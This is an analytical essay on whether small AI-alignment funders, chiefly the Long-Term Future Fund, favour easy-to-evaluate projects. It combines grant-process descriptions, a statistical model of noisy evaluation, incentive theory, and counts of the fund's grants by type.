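# Do small grantmakers favour alignment research that is easy to evaluate?

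## Small funders of alignment research and the claim about them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, "without unintentional or harmful behaviours", as the UK government puts it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and how to design a system that does not attempt them.

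Company laboratories and universities do much of the alignment research, but small nonprofits and independent researchers who live from grant to grant do some of it too. For years many of those grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund whose managers mostly had other jobs. A common worry is that such funds favour short projects by single people, which are easy to judge, over slow theoretical work and the shared tools and organisations that other researchers need.

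A former LTFF manager made part of this complaint in a comment on Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The former manager wrote that new organisations with large budgets, and projects with a novel theory of how they would help, took especially long to evaluate, so the managers were more likely to fund individuals. This account is about organisations and novelty, so extending it to mathematics and theory takes a further argument.

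### Three kinds of alignment work

Empirical researchers run experiments on AI models and usually produce a paper or a tool within months. One LTFF grantee, Logan Smith, received $40,000 every six months for two years. The fund's grant report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of Smith's team, which used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Many of the features corresponded to something a human can recognise.

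Conceptual research is work on definitions, theory and mathematics, where useful results may take years and early output is hard to judge. Vanessa Kosoy, whose grant Bergal lists among the fund's "great" ones, works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. She hopes to state precisely what it would mean for an agent to pursue its user's goals, and then to prove that some class of agents does so. Six months in, a grantmaker could not use an experiment to check whether that work is going well.

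Infrastructure means the shared resources other researchers depend on, such as software, datasets, computing power, laboratories and organisations. The LTFF gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that had built or helped maintain about 15 projects, including a map of AI safety organisations and a site that answers newcomers' questions. Two thirds of the money paid for 1.25 full-time positions for a year.

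The categories overlap, so any count of grants by type depends on how the person counting defines each type. For example, a tool that begins as an experiment can become infrastructure.

### How an application became a grant

Anyone could apply to the fund through an online form. It ran three application rounds a year until Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, switched it to rolling applications. EA Funds, which housed the fund, invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases.

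Managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. The AWF, a sister fund for animal welfare, put the share rejected at this stage at 40% when comparing the LTFF's process with its own. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the eleven months to March 2024 give a lower share, 153 of 825, or about 19%.

Each surviving application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who read it in detail and might also interview the applicant, read earlier work, contact references or consult outside experts. The investigator then wrote a short assessment and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded the bar, the estimated value a project must exceed to get money. In a 2023 appeal to donors, the Long-Term Future Fund said the bar had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 and was 2.9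 at the time of writing, when money was short. Managers mainly wanted to know whether a project was above or below the bar, so they scored the obvious cases loosely.

Most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund got a close look from only a few people. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (September 2023), one manager wrote that the vast majority of grants each had a single evaluator, followed by a sanity check from the chair. Another answer in the same thread gave the usual number of raters as two or three, with more for large or borderline requests.

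The fund's managers voted when they disagreed. For example, the grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development passed with the principal investigator's strong support, although two other managers who had examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar. Zhang and colleagues say the fund leaned towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that one person's excitement is a better guide to rare big successes than consensus is. This somewhat weakens the worry that small funders favour projects that are easy to judge, because under such a rule a project needs to strongly convince only one manager.

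After approval, the fund's host charity at the time, Effective Ventures, carried out due diligence and paid the grant. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same sequence for a sister fund with much the same team. At that fund, reviewers who know charity law check each approved grant, almost all pass, and the grantee then signs paperwork with an administrator.

### The LTFF beside larger funders

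From 2017 onwards, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count, an average of about $43,000 each. Its managers announced its closure in 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

Those are small sums in this field. Coefficient Giving, a large professional grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One of its recent grants, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is more than four times what the LTFF gave away in total.

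The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for a wider set of funders, though many of the estimates are best guesses from public information. Two funders in the table below choose grants in unusual ways. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process, in which funders choose how far to defer to each evaluator. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, individuals who make grants on their own judgement.

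| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Number of grants | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | 70 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | 8 |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | 1 |
| LTFF | $3M | no figure | 1 |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own figure of $351 million, probably because the two figures cover different sets of grants. With either figure, the LTFF accounted for roughly half a per cent of the 2025 giving that the bulletin lists.

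Governments pay for alignment research too. The UK's Alignment Project gave over £27 million to about 60 projects in its first round, in awards of £50,000 to £1 million, with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among the contributors. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. AI companies also employ safety teams. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund judged that these teams did a large fraction of all technical safety work, though it gave no number.

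The preferences of such a small fund are a concern mostly because a researcher who wanted six months' living costs had few other places to apply. The LTFF argued in the same essay that most major funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and EA Funds likewise writes that many institutional funders do not serve people who need a first $25,000. Both were raising money when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Still, the bulletin's figures imply an average grant of about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, which is consistent with their claims.

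### Evaluability and legibility

Evaluability is how accurately a grantmaker can judge a project's value in the time available. It depends on the grantmaker's expertise and time as well as on the project. A specialist with a week may judge a learning theory proposal quite well, while a generalist with an hour may do little better than guess.

A project is legible if a person outside it can readily see its merits. Wei Dai applies the word to safety problems in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, calling a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or sits in a common blind spot. In both uses, legibility depends on who is looking. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, favoured the Alignment Ecosystem Development grant partly because he had heard from many people the group had helped. He expected good infrastructure work to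 involve a lot of "illegible and diffuse support". Someone without his contacts would have seen a collection of websites of uneven quality, which is roughly how the doubters on the fund saw it.

The sparse autoencoder grants suggest that empirical research can be hard to evaluate even after its results are public. Linchuan Zhang, the 2024 report's main author, counted work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and by Anthropic among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft and objected strongly, arguing that only Anthropic's version gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and wrote that he lacked the technical expertise to settle it.

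Abstract work can come with credentials that are easy to evaluate. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, twelve days after the first conversation. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal. A grantmaker can recognise the medal's prestige without knowing any mathematics, though Coefficient Giving does not say that it decided the grant.

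### The claim in four links

The worry about small funders is a chain of four claims, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. Evaluators are short of time.
2. The shortage makes some kinds of work harder to judge than others.
3. Work that is harder to judge gets less money than its merit warrants.
4. The field's agenda shifts as a result.

The shortage of time is the easiest to document. Bergal reports that LTFF managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, while applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. One manager estimated in September 2023 that the fund ran on about 1.5 full-time equivalents. That is between three and four hours for each of the 878 applications, including correspondence and all other fund work. Quick rejections took less time, so serious candidates got more. Coefficient Giving, which has full-time staff, also names staff time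 as its main constraint.

A shortage of evaluation time would skew funding towards easily evaluated work only if haste impaired the judgement of conceptual research and infrastructure more than the judgement of a six-month experiment. If an extra hour improved the judgement of every proposal equally, a busy fund would make more mistakes, but they would be spread evenly across kinds of work.

Uncertainty alone does not necessarily lower a score either. A manager who cannot tell whether a project is worthless or excellent might score it low out of caution, or high because the potential benefit is large. Showing that hard-to-judge work gets less than it deserves requires a measure of merit other than the evaluator's own score, which grant databases do not contain.

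Half a per cent of the money is too little to set the field's agenda through volume alone. Any influence would most plausibly come from affecting who gets a first year of paid work and what they spend it on. If the researchers whom a small fund turns down find money elsewhere, the fund's errors may have little effect on the field.

### Why a low share of conceptual grants is not yet a bias

A fund may make few grants for conceptual research because few people apply for them. If it receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them for conceptual research, and accepts one in five of each kind, 10 of its 200 grants (5%) will be conceptual. The Long-Term Future Fund said that its own mix of grants depended a lot on the mix of requests, because it chose from open applications. In Zhang's 2023 thread, somebody asked whether the fund had turned down promising work on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical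 reasoning works. The manager who replied could not recall any such application.

A lower acceptance rate for conceptual work would be stronger evidence, but it too could arise without a preference for easily evaluated research, if the conceptual proposals were worth less. The 2023 appeal to donors included invented grants, blended from real applications, to show what the fund would support at different budgets. One was $85,000 for a computer science graduate to move into agent foundations, a branch of conceptual research on what goal-directed systems are. It fell below the funding bar at the time. But the imagined applicant had already spent an earlier grant on retraining "without substantial results", which could explain the low ranking as well as the topic could. Zhang's *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* supports this explanation. He writes that among in-scope projects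 that get serious consideration, most rejections come down to the person, or to the fit between person and project.

Equal acceptance rates would not show that a fund is unbiased either. If only unusually strong theorists apply, a fair evaluator should accept a larger share of them than of other applicants, so a rate of one in five for both groups would hide a bias against theory. The fund may also be partly responsible for how many people apply, since those who expect a refusal tend not to apply, or rewrite their plans to resemble work the fund has supported before.

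## Why scarce evaluation time could favour some projects over others

A fund can end up supporting mostly easy-to-judge work even if nobody there prefers such work. An evaluator who knows that an impression is unreliable should give it little weight. Hard-to-judge projects then all look roughly average, and a fund that is short of money turns them down.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses this effect in a model of hiring and admissions. Two groups of candidates have the same range of quality, but the decision maker measures it more precisely in the first group than in the second. The model applies to grants if the first group is, say, six-month experiments and the second is mathematical theory. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real fund.

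### A model of noisy evaluation

Suppose the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t. A value of 0 means an average application, which may still be a decent project. The evaluator sees only an impression of each project, which equals the true value plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation e. Projects that are hard to judge have a large e, as do projects the evaluator read in a hurry.

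A very good impression is partly luck, so a careful evaluator shrinks it towards the average:

estimate = impression × t² / (t² + e²)

If t = 1 and a project appears to have a value of 2, the best estimate of its true value is 1.6 when e = 0.5 but only 0.4 when e = 2. The estimate is lower in the second case because most of the variation in impressions is error.

Over many projects, the estimates have a standard deviation of t²/√(t² + e²), which is 0.89 for the easy-to-judge projects and 0.45 for the hard-to-judge ones, although the true values vary equally in both groups. With the bar at 0.8, about 19% of the easy-to-judge projects pass and about 4% of the hard-to-judge ones. In both groups, 21% of projects have a true value above 0.8.

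| Kind of project | t | e | Pass a bar of 0.8 | Pass a bar of 0 | Pass a bar of −0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to judge | 1 | 0.5 | 19% | 50% | 63% |
| Hard to judge | 1 | 2 | 4% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard to judge, with more evaluation time | 1 | 1 | 13% | 50% | 66% |
| Hard to judge, with a wider spread of true value | 3 | 2 | 37% | 50% | 55% |

If a fund with a bar of 0.8 receives equal numbers of easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge applications (the top two rows), five sixths of its grants go to the easy-to-judge ones. The evaluator has still treated every project alike, because a project that just reaches the bar has an expected value of 0.8 whichever group it comes from.

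### What the fund loses

An excellent project with a true value of 1.5, nearly twice the bar, passes 84% of the time if e = 0.5 and 11% if e = 2. Out of 100 hard-to-judge applications, 21 deserve money, and the fund supports about 2 of those 21, plus 2 that fall short. Out of 100 easy-to-judge applications, it supports about 15 of the 21 that deserve money.

If the bar stands for what the same money would achieve elsewhere, the gain from a grant is the project's value minus 0.8. A fund that could see true values would gain 12 units from 100 applications. The gain falls to about 9 units with e = 0.5 and about 0.7 with e = 2. Extra evaluation time that cuts e from 2 to 1 raises the gain to about 4.6 units.

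In this model, reserving money for hard-to-judge work to correct the skew would lower the total value of a fund's grants. The loss would be about 8% if the fund made the same total number of grants but passed equal shares of both groups. Emelianov and colleagues prove more generally that expected value peaks at the shares a careful evaluator would choose. A quota does not fix the underlying problem that the fund knows too little about some of its applications. In the model, though, each project's value doesn't depend on which others are funded. If a field benefits from having several different approaches under way, a quota could be worthwhile despite this loss.

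Small amounts of extra reading time add little value for hard-to-judge work. If every hour of reading adds independent evidence of the same quality, halving e takes four times as many hours. This adds about 3.9 units per 100 hard-to-judge applications and 2.1 per 100 easy-to-judge ones. But cutting e by a tenth, which takes about a quarter more reading, adds only 0.35 units per 100 hard-to-judge applications and 0.47 per 100 easy-to-judge ones. A fund with only a few spare hours would do better to spend them on easy-to-judge applications.

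### When the result changes

The skew depends on the bar being above the average application. If the bar is at the average, 0, half of each group passes. If it is at −0.3, only clearly weak projects fail, and hard-to-judge projects pass more often because they rarely look clearly weak. Emelianov and colleagues show that the direction of the skew flips when the decision maker accepts half of all candidates. The LTFF's initial screening had a low bar, since most applications passed it. If the model is right, hard-to-judge applications got through the screening easily and were disadvantaged later, when managers compared scores with the funding bar.

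In the model, hard-to-judge work is also cut proportionally more when a funder is short of money and raises its bar. If equal numbers of easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge projects apply, raising the bar from 0.8 to 1.0 reduces the hard-to-judge share of grants from about 17% to about 9%. The LTFF raised its bar in 2023, so its grants should have shifted towards easy-to-judge work around then, unless the mix of applications also changed.

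A wider spread of true value can outweigh the noise. Perhaps most theoretical projects lead nowhere and a few change the field. With t = 3 and e = 2, about 37% of projects pass a bar of 0.8, twice the rate for easy-to-judge work. If t for hard-to-judge work is about 1.5 instead, the two kinds pass equally often. So the claim about small funders depends partly on how much more the value of conceptual research varies than the value of experiments. An evaluator's scores can't be used to measure this difference, because they mix true value with error.

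The evaluator also has to discount unreliable impressions. An evaluator who compares raw impressions with the bar passes 36% of the hard-to-judge projects and 24% of the easy-to-judge ones, because large errors push many mediocre projects over the bar. The hard-to-judge projects that pass are worth 0.46 on average, well below the bar. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same reversal. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that if people pick the option with the highest estimate, the result is usually worse than the estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased.

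Grantmakers do not compute shrinkage factors, so it is unclear which evaluator they resemble. A manager who gives a middling score when unsure is shrinking informally, while one who gets carried away by a bold proposal is not. A fund with both kinds of manager could show no skew overall.

### Telling noise from prejudice

A fund might also dislike hard-to-judge work and mark it down by a fixed amount, which would lower that work's acceptance rate too. Hard-to-judge projects would then need to be better to pass, so those that only just passed would turn out better than the easy-to-judge projects that only just passed. With noise alone, projects at the bar would be equally good in both groups. Comparing these projects could therefore help distinguish dislike from noise, a test Arbuzov traces to the economist Gary Becker.

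Applying the test to grants would mean looking at projects near the bar, because averages mislead. In the example with a bar of 0.8, the unbiased evaluator's hard-to-judge grants are worth 0.98 on average and its easy-to-judge grants 1.29. A critic could conclude from that gap that the fund is too generous to theory, even though it is treating both groups correctly.

Noise in evaluation also affects who applies. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2024) models researchers who know how good their own projects are and must spend time applying. In the model, those with weaker projects stay away if reviewers judge accurately, because they expect to lose, but more of them apply if reviewers make large errors, because they then have a chance.

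If two fields compete in one panel, the field that reviewers judge more accurately takes most of the grants, but if each field's budget is proportional to its applications, the field with noisier evaluations gains. The European Research Council extended a proportional rule to all disciplines from 2015. Adda and Ottaviani estimated the noise in each field from reviewers' grades at Norway's research council, and found that a field with one standard deviation more noise gained about 0.4 standard deviations in budget share.

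The LTFF had one pool of money and one funding bar, so it was closer to the shared panel. Adda and Ottaviani's argument also gives another reason the acceptance rate for conceptual work might be low. If weak applicants expect to go undetected in conceptual work, the average application there may actually be worse.

### Reputation and referees

So far the evaluator has had only an impression of the proposal, but in practice the evaluator often knows something about the applicant too. The estimate is then a weighted average of what the evaluator expected beforehand and how good the proposal looks. With t = 1, the prior expectation gets a weight of 20% when e = 0.5 and 80% when e = 2. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) contains the same result for candidates who choose how hard to work. A decision maker puts more weight on the effort it knows the candidate has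 made when the signal is noisier.

This means reputation matters much more in conceptual research. Suppose a researcher's earlier work leads the evaluator to expect, accurately, a value of 1 instead of 0. The chance of passing a bar of 0.8 then rises from 19% to 59% for easy-to-judge projects, and from 4% to 67% for hard-to-judge ones. So a well-known theorist does slightly better than a well-known experimenter, but an unknown theorist has almost no chance.

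If this mechanism matters, we should expect a fund's conceptual grants to go disproportionately to people with a track record or friends who can vouch for them, and first-time applicants to get money mostly for experiments. Counting conceptual grants would miss this, because a few established theorists could keep the total up.

Relying on reputation is reasonable as long as reputation tracks quality. In *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, Valdivia counts a team's prestige, past awards and institution among the factors other than merit that skew research funding, and proposes adding an element of chance to selection. These views are compatible. Past awards are some evidence of quality, but a researcher who gets a first grant by luck can show it to the next funder, which gives them an advantage over an equally good researcher who missed out.

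Asking referees helps if their errors differ from the evaluator's. In a small field, the referees and the evaluator may have learned from the same people and share the same blind spots. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their opinions removes about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent judges. The average also looks more reliable than it is, because the judges' random errors cancel out. This matters when a fund decides whether to average several scores or trust one enthusiastic manager.

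### Applicants who change their plans

Applicants can guess what a fund is able to judge and choose their proposals accordingly. A researcher might be choosing between a theoretical project worth 1.5 and an experiment worth 1.0. With the noise levels used above, the theoretical project has an 11% chance of passing the bar and the experiment has a 50% chance. A researcher who needs the income will propose the experiment, although it is worth a third less.

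*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the general problem in employment. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. How demanding the job is for the worker depends on the total attention given to all the tasks. If the employer pays more for a measured result, the worker spends more time on that task and less on the others.

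Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics said that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Another example, closer to research infrastructure, is that factory workers paid per item may produce more items but take poor care of the machines they share. Similarly, a researcher whose next grant depends on papers has little reason to document a dataset or maintain software that others use.

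Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes for the same attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. This works only if the worker will put some effort into the unmeasured task without being rewarded. In the simplest case, worker and employer want the same thing, so no incentive pay is necessary. Many independent alignment researchers took up the work because they worry about AI, which puts them closer to this case than most employees. But a researcher on six-month grants does not have a fixed wage, even if the fund sets no targets, because the next grant depends on how the last one looked.

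The paper also recommends giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak incentives. A funder could copy this by judging experimental grants on their output and paying theorists a salary for several years, so that theorists would not have to produce quick results to keep working on theory.

An applicant who explains an unusual idea more clearly reduces e without changing the research, which does no harm. The harm comes from applicants choosing a different project to reduce e. If this is common, researchers would probably report that they would do slower or more theoretical work if their income were secure. Acceptance rates would not show the effect, because the fund never receives applications for the projects that researchers gave up.

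### Short grants that a fund can renew

A six-month grant is a sensible response to uncertainty because the fund can look at the results before deciding whether to pay for more. A project that fails then costs half a year's salary instead of several years', so the fund can also try people it knows little about.

How much this helps depends on how easily the fund can judge the results of the first six months. For an unknown project with an expected value of 0 and t = 1, the option to continue is worth about 0.09 units if the first results are easy to judge (e = 0.5), but only about 0.007 units if they are as hard to judge as theory (e = 2). Short grants therefore encourage a fund to experiment with risky projects that show results quickly, but do little for projects that are still hard to judge after half a year.

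Slow projects also face more funding decisions. A four-year project on six-month grants needs seven renewals. Even if each renewal independently had a 90% chance of success, the project would have less than an even chance of being funded to the end. The researcher can reduce this risk by producing something presentable every few months, but that takes time away from the main problem. A funder can also reduce it by promising not to drop people after a poor first year.

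Some evidence suggests that grant length affects researchers' priorities, but the effect looks small. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that longer grants make researchers focus less on speed. It also compared two kinds of grant from the US National Institutes of Health, one about 30% longer and 15% smaller than the other. Getting one instead of the other would change the probability that a researcher chose a particular strategy by only about one percentage point. Smaller grants were associated with more exploration of new directions, and larger grants with more exploitation of known ones. This is the opposite of what the standard theory would suggest, and it is mildly encouraging for a fund that makes small grants. But a 30% difference in length is modest, and the gap between six months and four years could matter much more.

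If short grants penalise slow work, conceptual researchers should get fewer renewals than empirical researchers who started with similar scores, and should leave sooner for employers or funders that offer longer commitments.

### Problems that are hard to see

Some projects are hard to fund because they address problems that evaluators do not recognise. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (November 2025) is mainly about what researchers should work on. Dai argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved, but that problems they do not understand would not delay the release. Solving a problem that leaders understand therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the others. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe,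 and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Dai adds that problems illegible to leaders are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, "and hence neglected". If so, the skew does more harm than it does in the model, where hard-to-judge projects are no better on average than the rest. Dai gives no data on funding. A follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists examples of illegible problems, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before they help with safety research.

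A problem's legibility is separate from how easy a project is to evaluate. A researcher could study an obscure problem with a simple experiment, while work on a famous problem could rely on mathematics that few people can follow. A fund could therefore be good at judging experiments and still overlook whole topics.

One commenter on Dai's post, who also stressed that legibility depends on the audience, pointed out that people who work on AI risk already understand dangers that the public does not. This makes it harder to extend the argument from company leaders to funders, since the managers of a specialist fund belong to that better-informed group. An AI-generated summary further down the thread attributes a similar reply to the researcher Rohin Shah, but it was posted as an example of the model's hallucinations.

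Another commenter distinguished four reasons a problem can be illegible: it affects only future systems, it takes a long chain of reasoning to understand, it conflicts with a mistaken assumption about current systems, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. More evaluation time would help most with the long chain of reasoning. It would help less when all of a fund's managers share a mistaken assumption, which the fund could overcome only by consulting people who think differently.

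The strongest disagreement was over whether illegible problems deserve more money at all. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and that more legible problems may tend to be more important. Another argued that legible problems are easier to make progress on because researchers can demonstrate them in experiments. Dai also describes a counterargument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that solving an illegible problem, such as aligning much more capable systems, may depend on first solving a more legible one, such as aligning current models. If any of these views is right, a fund that prefers legible problems may be choosing well.

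A commenter who had given up income to work on neglected problems asked, from the applicant's side, how anyone can tell which people in that position are making something worthwhile understandable and which are wasting their time. If the answer depends on who is judging, funders with different backgrounds should support noticeably different topics, even with the same goals and the same amount of time.

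## What the Long-Term Future Fund's grant records show

The LTFF published payout reports that list most of its grants and explain some of them. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months from January 2022, and a report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the next eleven. Together they account for 468 grants, more than half of the roughly 820 that EA Funds counts over the fund's lifetime.

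| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Acceptance rate, excluding initial rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Median grant (public grants only) | just under $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Grants left unreported at the grantee's request | 52 ($1.41M) | 13 ($0.53M) |

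The fund became much more selective between the two periods. Applications kept rising, reaching 90 a month in early 2023, while donations fell. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The bar then rose further, peaked around September 2023, and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level when the second report came out.

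In both periods the typical grant was a stipend for one person. Managers often aimed for about 70% of what the grantee could earn in industry, so the size of a stipend depends mainly on its length and the person's earning power. The average grant barely changed, but grants of $20,000 or less fell from just over half of the public list to 42%. Descriptions from early 2022 often omit the length. The lengths given in the 2022–23 list are usually between three months and a year, with a few exceptions such as two years for John Burden's research on risks from large AI models ($209,501).

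### Counting the AI research grants

Zhang and colleagues made 128 of their 141 grants public, most with a sentence or two on their purpose, which is enough for a rough count by type. The count covers 91 of the public grants. It excludes the other 37, whose stated purpose was governance, biosecurity, forecasting, public communication or something else outside technical AI safety.

Grants are classified by their public descriptions, using the three kinds of work set out earlier (empirical, conceptual and infrastructure) plus a category for training. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, counts as empirical. Infrastructure includes software and the courses, events and organisations that serve other researchers. Training covers grants mainly for study, a master's degree or a change of career. Eighteen descriptions fit two of these types or none, so they count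 as unclear. For example, several grantees combined experiments with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn.

| Type | Grants | Total | Average | 6 months or less | 9 to 12 months | No length given | To organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical | 42 | $1.41M | $34,000 | 29 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Conceptual | 7 | $0.35M | $50,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
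| Infrastructure | 9 | $0.94M | $105,000 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Training | 15 | $0.50M | $33,000 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 18 | $0.78M | $43,000 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 91 | $3.98M | $44,000 | 53 | 12 | 26 | 12 |

Another person applying the same rule would probably put a few grants in different rows, but the main pattern would stay the same. Of the 65 grants with a stated length, 53 lasted six months or less and none lasted more than a year. Individuals and informal teams received 79 of the 91 grants, if the nine anonymous grantees were all individuals. Two of the twelve organisations received their grants only to pay one named researcher.

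The fund did mostly make short grants to individuals, partly by choice. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report announced that the fund would keep focusing on small projects and individuals, where it thought it had an advantage over other donors. Linchuan Zhang was later asked, in the comments on the fund's 2023 appeal to donors, whether a small research group would have a better chance than its members applying separately. He replied that he saw no bias towards groups and that the fund's actual choices probably leaned slightly towards individuals. A fund that specialises in individuals will make few grants to organisations however well it can judge them, so its mix of recipients is weak evidence of whether it favours research that is easy to evaluate.

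The fund made 42 empirical grants and 7 conceptual ones, a ratio of six to one. This imbalance is harder to attribute to policy, since the fund never announced a preference for experiments. Even if all 18 unclear grants and all 13 unreported ones were conceptual, empirical grants would still outnumber conceptual ones by 42 to 38.

Infrastructure gets more funding than the usual complaint suggests. It received a tenth of the grants but almost a quarter of the money, and the average infrastructure grant was three times as large as the average empirical one. More than half of that money went to two projects: $275,000 for a platform for interpretability research on language models, and $272,800 for Apart Research, which runs short research sprints and fellowships. The 2022–23 list also has large infrastructure grants, including $316,000 for MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers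 with established mentors.

Five of the nine infrastructure grants paid for courses, fellowships or events, which produce more researchers. Only two paid mainly for research software, and none paid for a shared dataset or a computing cluster. If infrastructure means tools that working researchers depend on, the fund supported little of it in those eleven months.

### Did the higher bar push out theory?

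If conceptual work is harder to judge, a higher bar should cut it proportionally more. The 2022–23 list allows a rough test, because the bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. Applying the same counting rule to both lists gives these figures:

| Decision date | Conceptual | Empirical | Conceptual share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to October 2022 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
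| November 2022 to April 2023 | 12 | 14 | 46% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 7 | 42 | 14% |

The share of conceptual grants fell sharply, as predicted, but the timing doesn't fit the prediction well. The share didn't fall when the funding bar first rose, in November 2022, and it didn't recover as the bar came back down. Of the clearly classifiable research grants dated January to April 2024, one was conceptual and 15 were empirical.

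A change in who applied may explain the drop better. Thirteen of the 42 empirical grants in the later list continued projects that the grantees had begun or developed at MATS, which had grown quickly and sent the fund many applicants who already had a mentor and an experiment under way. About half of the 42 were for interpretability, which was becoming popular throughout the field. But the number of conceptual grants also fell, from 12 in six months to 7 in twelve months, so the increase in empirical applicants can't fully explain the drop unless they displaced theorists who would otherwise have been funded.

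The comparison is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Around fifty research grants in the 2022–23 list have descriptions too vague to sort, such as "Research on AI safety", and they outnumber the grants that can be sorted. If nearly all of them were empirical, most of the drop would disappear.

The fund at one point raised the bar for its most common type of grant, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations a network performs. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as mild to moderate. They thought other funders and employers now covered the area better, and they wanted to encourage technical work on other agendas. A preference for research that is easy to evaluate would not by itself explain this change.

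### How the fund came to support theorists

The seven conceptual grants in the later list went mostly to people whose work the fund already had some way to judge. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas received $14,880 each for a study they had finished on what happens when someone optimises an imperfect measure of what they want. Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin were looking for a mathematical definition of modularity in neural networks, and the fund had paid for their earlier work on the subject. Cole Wyeth was starting a PhD under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The exception was Roman Leventov, who received $6,669 for plans that included a review paper on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals.

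The seventh grant, $200,000 for a year of John Wentworth's research, was the largest to any named individual in the later list. Wentworth studies the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says roughly that very different learning systems will come to describe the world with the same concepts. The fund had given him $35,000 in 2021 and $180,000 in 2022. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six managers gave the 2021 application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. The uncertainty of theoretical work evidently did not stop the managers from scoring it highly, at least when they knew the theorist's work.

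Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents is about as hard to judge as anything the fund supported. The fund gave her $100,000 in its November 2020 round and another $100,000 in 2023 to cover half her stipend for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for alignment theory, paid the other half.

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, wrote that his view of the work's quality was "primarily indirect". He had engaged relatively little with the central research agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on a decent number of positive references and on comments Kosoy had made in other discussions, which suggested to him that she understood the alignment problem deeply. He added that he was deferring so much to others that he did not particularly trust his own predictions about the research.

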